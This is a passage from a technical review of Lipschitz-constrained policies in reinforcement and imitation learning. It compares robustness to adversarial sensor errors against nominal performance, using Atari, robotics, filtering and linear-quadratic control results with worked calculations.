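Each unit of the network adds its own offsets to its inputs, sorts the absolute values from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is below 1. The weights sum to at most 1. Changing each input by at most ζ changes each sorted value by at most ζ, so the unit's output also changes by at most ζ.

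Such a network was hard to train by reinforcement learning, because its layers need to be centred on typical inputs, which keep shifting as the policy learns. Nie and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary teacher policy, recorded 100,000 of its states and actions, and trained the Lipschitz network to copy them. Because the Lipschitz network learned from undisturbed demonstrations, these results bear more directly on cloning than the Pong results above.

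The next table shows returns on four Atari games. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 5/255 of the brightness range. The last column gives the return of the best earlier method in the comparison under the same attack.

| Game | Ordinary, accurate | Ordinary, attacked | Lipschitz, accurate | Lipschitz, attacked | Best earlier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 |
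| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 31,545 |
| Pong | 21 | −20.9 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,324 | 1,318 | 1,183 |

The Lipschitz student lost almost no performance with accurate images. On two games with varying levels, it scored higher than the ordinary network on levels outside the training set (4.65 to 4.22 and 7.33 to 6.65), although the first difference is about the size of the reported error. Its performance dropped slightly on two control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft. Nie and colleagues suggest that the part of training that widens the gaps may restrict what the network can express.

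If every action in an undisturbed run has a certificate, no attack within the limit can alter the run. The first action stays the same, so the second state does too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The return is therefore unchanged, and no factor of 1/(1 − γ) enters. But certificates can't cover every possible state if readings vary continuously and the policy sometimes switches between actions, because the top two scores must tie somewhere in between, where the gap is zero (own derivation). The guarantee therefore depends on whether the system passes near such a state.

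On the Atari games, Nie and colleagues could certify between 99.69 and 100 per cent of the student's actions against changes of one brightness level, but the main comparison allows changes of five. Even at one level, the lowest share leaves about three in every thousand decisions uncertified, which could be enough for an attacker if they include important ones.

The evidence for robustness to changes of five brightness levels comes from attacks. The standard attack used ten gradient steps to try to change the policy's decision, not to lower its return. Some of the results show that it didn't find the worst case. An attacker allowed five levels can do anything that one allowed three can, yet the student's measured return on RoadRunner was 39,766 at three levels and 40,905 at five. The difference is within the reported spread and could be chance, but the true worst-case return can't rise as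 the limit grows. The network's design may also hinder gradient-based attacks. When ρ is small, each unit responds mainly to its few largest values, and the gradient gives little information about the rest (own inference).

Nie and colleagues tried stronger attacks on two games, including one that starts from several random points and chooses the change with the lowest estimated return. With 20 brightness levels on Freeway, the student still scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method.

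### Bounds that vary with the state

A single Lipschitz bound on the whole policy has to be loose enough to allow the sharpest response the policy needs at any state. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes how researchers moved from early penalties that imposed a form of global Lipschitz continuity towards local penalties, because the early ones restricted the policy too much.

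*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gave the policy network an adaptive Lipschitz constant to prevent action fluctuation, where consecutive actions differ sharply although the state has hardly changed. Such fluctuation wears out mechanical parts and can be dangerous. In experiments, the network produced significantly smoother actions than an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues use the same name for a different network, which has one global bound.

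A state-dependent limit suits an expert that is steep only in places. The earlier expert has a slope of 5 on a stretch of width 0.1 and a slope of 0.1 elsewhere. A local limit could allow the steep stretch while preventing steep swings between other demonstrations. But the policy remains vulnerable on that stretch, where an error of 0.03 in the measured state can change the action by 0.15, compared with only 0.003 far from it (own calculation). An attacker would therefore wait until the state was near the steep stretch.

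Limiting the slope at each state can also fail to limit how much the action changes. One way to impose a local limit K is to divide the network's output by its slope at the current state and multiply by K. Suppose the original output is 1 at x = 1, and its slope is 1 just below that point and 2 just above, as can happen with ReLU activations. With K = 1, the new output has a slope of 1 on both sides but jumps from 1 to 0.5 at x = 1 (own calculation). A tiny change in the measured state can then change the action by 0.5. A user who needs a guarantee would have to rule out such jumps separately.

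Song et al. (2025), in *LipsNet++*, attribute fluctuating actions to noisy observations and a policy that is not smooth. Their network extends the 2023 LipsNet with a filter layer that learns which frequencies in the observations to keep and which to suppress. A second layer has a penalty on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the actions with respect to the inputs. They report the best noise robustness and smoothness to date in simulated and real-world experiments. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that LipsNet controls the size of the Jacobian while the policy runs, whereas LipsNet++ limits it during training.

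Smooth actions are not the same thing as robustness to false readings. If J is the policy's Jacobian, s the state and n the sensor error, the action changes at the rate

J · (rate of change of s + rate of change of n).

A smaller Jacobian reduces the effect of both terms, and a filter reduces rapid changes in n. A constant error doesn't change over time, so it adds nothing directly to the fluctuation. A measure of smoothness can therefore miss an attack that shifts every reading by the same amount and slowly drives the machine off course. A filter that removes fast noise would also let that shift through.

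### Walking robots and robot arms

Researchers who train humanoid robots in simulation use Lipschitz penalties mainly so that the policy will work on the real machine. A simulated motor may follow rapid changes in its commands that a real one can't. The Lipschitz-constrained policy, or LCP, penalises the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the state. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each action component for exploration, the average squared gradient is

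(sum of the squared entries of J)/σ².

Training can therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the policy or by increasing σ where possible (own derivation). Like other gradient penalties, this penalty gives no certified bound.

These penalties also take time to compute. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) found that an ordinary network with a penalty on the full Jacobian needed almost twice as many learning iterations as other methods, and each iteration took about 1.5 times as long, so training took roughly three times as long overall (own calculation). LCP needs less computation because it penalises the slope only in the direction of the sampled action. The paper's own policy, which is linear in the state with time-varying coefficients, learned fastest with the full penalty and added little computation.

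*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation. It compares both methods with unregularised training and with rewards that discourage high joint speeds, accelerations, torques or changes in torque. The tests measure joint motion, energy and task return across three training runs and 1,000 simulated environments of ten seconds each. These are sensible measures for protecting motors, but the tests don't search for damaging sensor errors, so they can't show how the policies would perform under attack.

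A diffusion policy generates an action by starting with random noise and refining it step by step to fit the observation. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) makes this refinement contractive, so that nearby partly refined actions move closer together, and runs policies on a Franka robot arm using camera images, depth images and joint sensors. The paper notes that Lipschitz penalties in other fields mostly aim to improve generalisation and that researchers had not extended the methods it reviews to diffusion models.

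Contraction and a Lipschitz bound limit different things. Contraction damps errors in the half-finished action, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the response to the observation. The two are related, though. Let z be the half-finished action, and suppose that it follows dz/dt = F(z, x) for a time T, where x is the reading. If two half-finished actions for the same reading approach each other at a rate of at least κ, and F changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the reading, a false reading of size ζ changes the final action by at most

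ℓζ(1 − e^(−κT))/κ,

for the same starting noise. With T = 1 and κ = 3, this is about 0.32ℓζ, compared with ℓζ if the half-finished actions neither approach nor separate, and 6.4ℓζ if they separate at a rate of 3 (own derivation). Contraction can therefore make a diffusion policy much less sensitive to false readings, but only if ℓ is small enough, and a network that reads camera images may have a very large ℓ unless its training limits that too.

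## Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable

Someone who calls the tradeoff unavoidable could mean any of three things:

- No policy has both the lowest cost with accurate readings and the lowest cost under attack.
- Every change that lowers one of these costs raises the other.
- Lowering α gives the best available compromise between the two.

### What each claim requires

If exactly one policy has the lowest cost with accurate readings, no other policy can be best both with accurate readings and under attack. Whether any policy is best in both cases therefore depends only on whether this nominal optimum also has the lowest cost under attack.

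The tradeoff is sometimes unavoidable. Consider linear policies without memory for the scalar plant with a = 0.9 and starting states between −1 and 1. If a policy's gain is above the expert's 0.51, an attacker can exaggerate every reading by ζ, so that the action misses the expert's intended action by more than 0.51ζ at every step. The expert's own policy misses by at most 0.51ζ. If the gain is below 0.51, the attacker can shrink every reading and weaken an already weak correction. The expert's policy has the lowest worst-case cost of any linear policy until the errors can exceed about 0.53, roughly half the largest starting deviation. Beyond that, a policy with slightly lower gain does better under attack, and no linear policy is best both with and without an attack (own calculation).

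Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable also depends on how robustness is measured. Suppose it is measured by deterioration S instead of total cost. A policy that ignores its readings has S = 0, so if false readings can worsen the expert's performance at all, the expert is not best on both nominal performance and robustness.

Some changes improve both scores, even where no single policy is best on both. Lowering the gain on this plant from 0.8 to 0.51 reduces the cost with accurate readings from 1.66 to 1.46. With errors of up to 0.2, it also reduces the worst cost under attack from at least 2.05 to 1.70 (own calculation). One score has to get worse only if the starting policy is efficient, so that no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

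Lowering α may also lead to inefficient policies. On the unstable plant described earlier, it raises both the cost and the harm from false readings. It can also be inefficient on a stable plant. Suppose a machine consists of two copies of the plant with a = 0.8, each starting 1 from its target, and an attacker can falsify only the second sensor. The expert's gain is 0.46 on both copies, and the total cost is 2.74. A cap of 0.1 lowers both gains to 0.1 and raises the cost to 3.96. Lowering only the second gain to 0.1 protects the machine just as well and raises the cost only to 3.35, but the cap rules this policy out because its Lipschitz constant is still 0.46 (own calculation).

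### When the sensor noise changes

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that a strict tradeoff does exist for a filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy readings. Their motivating example is a vehicle that uses a learned function to turn camera images into position readings. The training data show how noisy those readings are, but the noise may be quite different in rain.

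Their filter predicts the next state from a linear model and then corrects the prediction by a fixed gain g times the difference between the reading and the prediction. They score it by its mean squared error under the training noise and by its sensitivity, the rate at which that error grows with the noise variance. For a single state variable that shrinks by a factor a per step, with process noise of variance q and sensor noise of variance r,

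error = [(1 − g)²q + g²r] / [1 − a²(1 − g)²]

sensitivity = g² / [1 − a²(1 − g)²].

With a = 0.9 and q = r = 1, the formulas give (own calculation):

| Filter gain g | Error under training noise | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusts each reading fully) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 (most accurate) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 0 (ignores the readings) | 5.26 | 0 |

The Kalman filter, the standard optimal filter for this problem, is the most accurate under the training noise. The filter with g = 0.3 is more accurate than the Kalman filter once the real noise variance is more than about 2.4 times the variance in the training data.

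The theorem shows that, for systems with any number of variables, the lowest sensitivity a linear filter can reach strictly falls as the allowed error rises from the Kalman filter's error to that of a filter that ignores its readings. The tradeoff is therefore unavoidable among filters that already have the lowest possible sensitivity for their error. A filter that gives its readings too much weight doesn't face this tradeoff, since moving from g = 1 to g = 0.6 improves both columns.

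The main proof assumes the system is stable on its own. Al Makdah and colleagues extend the proof to unstable systems, where ignoring the readings is no longer the least sensitive choice. For a = 1.2, the least sensitive gain is 0.31 (own calculation).

The proof covers the filter but not the control loop built on it. The evidence for the loop comes from simulating a vehicle with the same kind of dynamics as the one in the 2021 experiments. A controller using the Kalman filter tracked its path better than one using a less sensitive filter under the training noise and under small changes to it, but worse when the noise variance was 25 times larger. The researchers also repeated the estimation test with non-Gaussian noise from a driving simulator, and the most accurate of six filters was again the most sensitive.

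This attacker is mild because it changes the variance of the noise, and the sensitivity, as the paper points out, is an average over all possible values of that noise. The Lipschitz analysis instead considers the worst single state error within a limit.

### When an adversary pushes the plant

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) quantifies how much nominal performance linear policies lose in exchange for robustness. Random pushes of variance σ² in each direction act on the plant, along with pushes from an adversary who knows the policy and has seen all the noise so far. The policy reads the state exactly, so the results do not cover false readings.

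The adversary pays h² for each unit of energy in its pushes. The attenuation level h sets how much robustness the design demands. A smaller h makes pushing cheaper and forces a more cautious policy, while an infinite h gives back the ordinary LQR. For the scalar plant x' = ax + u with stage cost x² + u², the robust gain is

k = aM/(1 + M), with M = Ph²/(h² − P),

where Px² is the cost of a deviation x when the adversary also plays its best, net of what the adversary pays. Since M is larger than P, the policy corrects a deviation as if it were more expensive than it is.

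These results are for a = 0.8 and σ = 1, without discounting. The fourth column is the largest ratio of the combined state and action signal to the pushes, with each measured by the square root of its energy. The last column is the worst long-run displacement under false readings of size ζ (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

| h | Gain | Normal cost per step | Amplification of pushes | Displacement from false readings |
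|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (LQR) | 0.46 | 1.370 | 1.66 | 0.70ζ |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.371 | 1.63 | 0.71ζ |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.391 | 1.52 | 0.73ζ |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.466 | 1.39 | 0.77ζ |
| 1.28 (the minimum) | 0.80 | 1.640 | 1.28 | 0.80ζ |

The policy can gain some robustness with almost no loss of nominal performance. At h = 2 it amplifies pushes about 9 per cent less than the LQR and performs 1.6 per cent worse in normal operation. Lowering h from 1.5 to the minimum reduces amplification by 8 per cent but worsens normal performance by 12 per cent. Making the policy more robust to pushes raises its gain throughout, whereas a Lipschitz cap limits the gain. It also makes the policy slightly less robust to false readings.

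In general, Lee and colleagues bound the extra normal cost from above by a quantity of order

σ²h⁻⁴/ν

and from below by one of order

σ²h⁻⁴η².

ν measures how well the actions can move the state in the direction they control worst, and η measures how far pushes can move the state under the LQR in the direction most exposed to them. Each is a singular value of a controllability gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of an input over time. ν is the smallest singular value when the input is the action, and η is the largest when the input is the push. The extra cost in the table approaches the h⁻⁴ pattern. Doubling h from 2 to 4 divides the extra cost by 21, and doubling h again divides it by 17, close to the limit of 16.

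The lower bound proves that robustness reduces nominal performance whenever the bound's conditions hold and no deviation disappears completely in one step under the LQR, because the bound is then positive. The upper bound grows as ν shrinks, but the extra cost itself need not. Suppose the action enters the scalar plant multiplied by b, with h = 8. As b falls from 1 to 0.1, the extra cost rises 28-fold. At b = 0.01 it is only half what it was at b = 1, because the action then has so little effect that the choice of policy hardly matters (own calculation).

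The bounds also assume that h is large enough and that the adversary is penalized for its perturbations. Lee and colleagues note in their 2023 extension that an adversary with a fixed energy budget gives a different tradeoff. They conjecture that this tradeoff depends on the plant in a similar way, and their fixed-budget simulations are consistent with that.

One simulation used a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. Under purely random pushes, the LQR did best, with the robust policy close behind. The robust policy did best against an adversary, as expected from its design. It also did best when the average push drifted slowly up and down, even without an adversary.

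### When an adversary falsifies the readings

*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof that most closely matches the threat considered here. The adversary sees the true state and all the sensor readings, then adds an error of limited total size to them. The estimator multiplies the readings by a matrix L to estimate the state.

With one state variable and one reading, L is a single number ℓ, and |ℓ| is the estimator's Lipschitz constant. The attacker always pushes the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. If the estimation error is Gaussian with mean square m, the attack raises the mean square to

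m + 2ℓζ√(2m/π) + ℓ²ζ².

Let the state have variance 1, the sensor noise variance 0.25, and the attacker a limit of ζ = 0.5. Then m = (1 − ℓ)² + 0.25ℓ², which gives the following errors (own calculation):

| ℓ | Normal error | Error under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

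Flattening the estimator from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces both errors. Between 0.8 and about 0.62, lowering one error raises the other, and below that both errors rise. The difference between the two errors, which corresponds to the deterioration S, keeps falling throughout the table. Someone who plotted only that difference against the normal error would see a tradeoff over the whole range from 0.8 to 0 and might choose an estimator that makes both errors worse.

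For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this difference that agree in the term proportional to ζ and differ only in the ζ² term. For the Kalman filter, the guaranteed damage grows when the readings carry little information about every part of the state, because an accurate estimator must then react strongly to small signals, including the attacker's. Less obviously, more sensor noise can lower a separate upper bound, because a filter designed for noisier readings gives them less weight.

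The researchers also tested a nonlinear estimator, a small neural network with two layers of ten units, and its tradeoff curve was roughly the same as that of the linear estimators. The search for attacks on the network may have missed the worst ones, so its true errors under attack could be higher than those plotted. The result is some evidence that nonlinear estimators can't easily avoid the tradeoff, though only for a small network on systems with two state variables.

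None of these proofs concerns imitation learning with a Lipschitz bound. They all assume a known linear system and use linear policies or filters. The estimation results also omit feedback, so a false reading doesn't affect the system's later states.

### The same dispute about classifiers

Researchers have had a similar debate about image classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2019) argued from simplified models that high accuracy on normal data conflicts with high accuracy under attack.

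A small example shows how this can happen. Let the label be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. A hundred weak features each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. Now let an attacker shift every feature by 0.6 toward the wrong label. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only 0.1 per cent of the time. The strong feature, where it was correct, shrinks from 1 to 0.4 in size but keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95 per cent of the time. To exceed 95 per cent on normal data, a classifier has to use the weak features, whose average the attacker can reverse (own calculation).

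Yang and colleagues (2020) and Béthune and colleagues (2022) argued instead that smooth classifiers can be accurate. The argument is easiest to see if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart. A classifier can then use the sign of a function f, where f(x) is half the distance from x to the nearest example labelled −1, minus half the distance to the nearest example labelled +1. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it is at least r on every positive example and at most −r on every negative one. The classifier therefore labels every example correctly, and no attack smaller than r can change those labels (own derivation).

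The two arguments are compatible, because in the example with weak features the classes overlap and no such gap exists. Which argument applies depends on the data. The thesis *Learning Robust Models for Control* likewise attributes the tradeoff to the way the data are drawn and says that it doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

A learner may fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when one exists. Zhang and colleagues describe two explanations for this. Nakkiran (2019) suggested that such classifiers may be too complex for current types of model. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found a tradeoff in a problem with a convex loss, where the best predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Because a convex loss has no bad local minima and a perfect predictor was available, neither optimisation nor the choice of model could explain the tradeoff. The likely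 cause is therefore the limited amount of training data.

### What changes when actions are continuous

The existence argument for classifiers relies on only the sign of the output mattering. As with the action scores in the Atari games, scaling down the outputs lowers the Lipschitz constant without changing any choice, so a Lipschitz bound on its own doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy. Scaling down a control policy's outputs does change its behaviour, because a hundredth of the steering angle is a different action. The gap between classes also has no equivalent in control. An expert driver steers a little more for a slightly larger deviation, so the correct action changes gradually across neighbouring states.

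The argument from confusable inputs carries over, and it limits how closely any policy that acts only on the current reading can match the expert under attack. Suppose two states are at most 2ζ apart and the expert's actions in them differ by Δ. The attacker can make both states produce the same reading, halfway between them. The policy then takes the same action in both, and in at least one of them that action differs from the expert's by at least Δ/2. Neither a smaller Lipschitz constant, more data, nor a larger network can lower this bound (own derivation).

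For a linear expert, the intended actions at two states 2ζ apart in the steepest direction differ by 2α*ζ, so an attack can make any policy wrong by at least α*ζ. The expert's own policy is never wrong by more than α*ζ under attack, and it isn't wrong at all without one. If the score is the largest distance from the expert's intended action, a linear expert is therefore best both with and without an attack, so there is no tradeoff. In the earlier stability example, a cap of 0.1 raised this distance under attack from 0.255 to 0.87.

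When a flatter policy beats a linear expert under attack, the reason must be how action errors accumulate in the plant and how the cost function weighs them. The plant's dynamics and the cost function therefore matter more to this question than classifier theory, which includes neither.

### Cases with little or nothing to trade

With good data, a cap above α* doesn't reduce performance in normal operation, but it also doesn't make the learned policy more robust than the expert. Any benefit comes from keeping the learned policy from being steeper than the expert.

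A Lipschitz cap can improve both nominal performance and robustness. A learner that fits noise in the demonstrations may end up with a gain of 0.8 where the expert has 0.51, and the earlier calculation showed that lowering it reduces the cost with and without an attack. An experiment that compares a capped policy with an overfitted one can therefore find no tradeoff, but tightening the cap further may still worsen nominal performance.

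Another case is an expert who is sharper than the task requires. Let a vehicle's speed be its action, limited to between −1 and 1, and let the cost be the squared distance from the target added up over time. The best policy drives at full speed towards the target and switches direction abruptly there, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Under a cap of α, and with evenly spread demonstrations, the learner drives at full speed until it is 1/α away and then slows down in proportion to the distance. From a starting distance of 1, its cost is

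1/3 + 1/(6α³),

compared with 1/3 for the expert. A cap of 5 therefore costs 0.4 per cent, a cap of 2 costs 6 per cent and a cap of 1 costs 50 per cent (own derivation). Near the target, a reading error of 0.01 can send the expert at full speed in the wrong direction, but it changes the speed of the policy with α = 5 by only 0.05. The pendulum policies described earlier, which lost little reward under a moderate bound, may have worked for the same reason.

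As with the earlier expert who steers abruptly around an obstacle, the largest learning error stays at 1 however large α is, so bounds based on that error do not reflect this improvement. The cost falls because the disagreement shrinks to a region where it has little effect.

Robustness can improve performance even without an adversary when the model used for design is inaccurate. Lee and colleagues designed controllers to balance a pole using a linear approximation of its motion, then simulated the full nonlinear motion with only a little random noise. The robust controller did significantly better than the standard optimal controller, which was optimal only for the approximation. Designing for an adversary had also protected against the approximation's errors. The advantage grew as the camera watched a lower point on the pole. Every model of a real machine is approximate, so some robustness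 may improve normal performance at least as much as it reduces it.

Finally, part of a measured loss in nominal performance can come from the network architecture, as in the Pong experiment. Lowering α with different types of layers will give different tradeoff curves, none of which is necessarily the best the task allows.

### Alternatives to a single bound

The limit from confusable states suggests a better target than making the policy equally flat everywhere. In the earlier example, the expert has a slope of 5 on a stretch of width 0.1 and a slope of 0.1 everywhere else. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.2. For each reading, a midpoint policy takes the action halfway between the largest and smallest actions the expert would take across the states that could have produced it. No policy that acts on one reading at a time can have a smaller worst-case action error. The table compares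 the midpoint policy with policies whose slopes are capped at 1 and 0.1 (own calculation).

| Policy | Steepest slope | Worst error, accurate readings | Worst error, false readings | Where it differs from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 0 | 0.51 | nowhere |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | within 0.27 of the stretch's centre |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.265 | at every state except the centre |
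| Midpoint | 2.55 | 0.245 | 0.265 | within 0.25 of the centre, except at the centre itself |

The midpoint policy matches the flattest policy on both worst-case errors, and it agrees with the expert exactly beyond 0.25 from the centre. Its slope reaches 2.55, so a cap of 1 on the slope would exclude it. Sensitivity that varies with the state can therefore beat a single global bound, at least for one action at a time. However, the engineer has to know ζ, and a policy designed for errors of 0.2 may do badly if the errors reach 0.4. A Lipschitz bound, by contrast, limits the change in the action for errors of every size.

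Adversarial training looks for such policies automatically. It resembles the local smoothing described earlier, but it searches for the false reading that makes the action most wrong instead of the one that changes it most. The search is approximate in practice, but if it were exact, data were unlimited and policies were scored on their worst demonstration, the midpoint policy would be one of the best solutions.

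If the learner also has a model or simulator of the plant, it can train against the cost of a whole trajectory instead of the error in one action. This problem has an exact answer in the linear results above, where training against pushes raised the gain on the stable plant, which no Lipschitz cap could have done. A learner with only recordings can't train this way, because it doesn't know the plant. Barbara and colleagues leave open whether Lipschitz-bounded networks could reduce the need for adversarial training or should be combined with it.

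A policy can also use earlier readings to check the current one. In the table of filters, trusting each reading fully gave an error of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 1.00, while the Kalman filter reduced these to 0.60 and 0.41. A policy that acts on the filtered estimate can improve on both measures because it uses information that a policy without memory lacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested filters on readings that drifted in a regular wave, one designed to withstand an adversary did substantially better than the Kalman filter, though the Kalman filter was still the best without drift.

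A persistent attacker can get around much of this. If every reading is too high by the same amount, the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.60 still passes on 94 per cent of the error, because a constant shift looks like a real change in the state (own calculation). Filtering also needs some knowledge of how the plant moves, and the expert's recordings show this only for the expert's behaviour.

A Lipschitz bound is harder to interpret when the policy has memory. Suppose a policy multiplies the average of its last four readings by a gain of k. Its Lipschitz constant over all four readings together is k/2, half that of a policy that applies the same gain to only the latest reading. Yet a constant error of ζ in every reading changes the action by kζ under both policies (own derivation). A policy with memory may therefore have a smaller certified bound only because its input space is larger, without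 being more robust to a constant sensor error.
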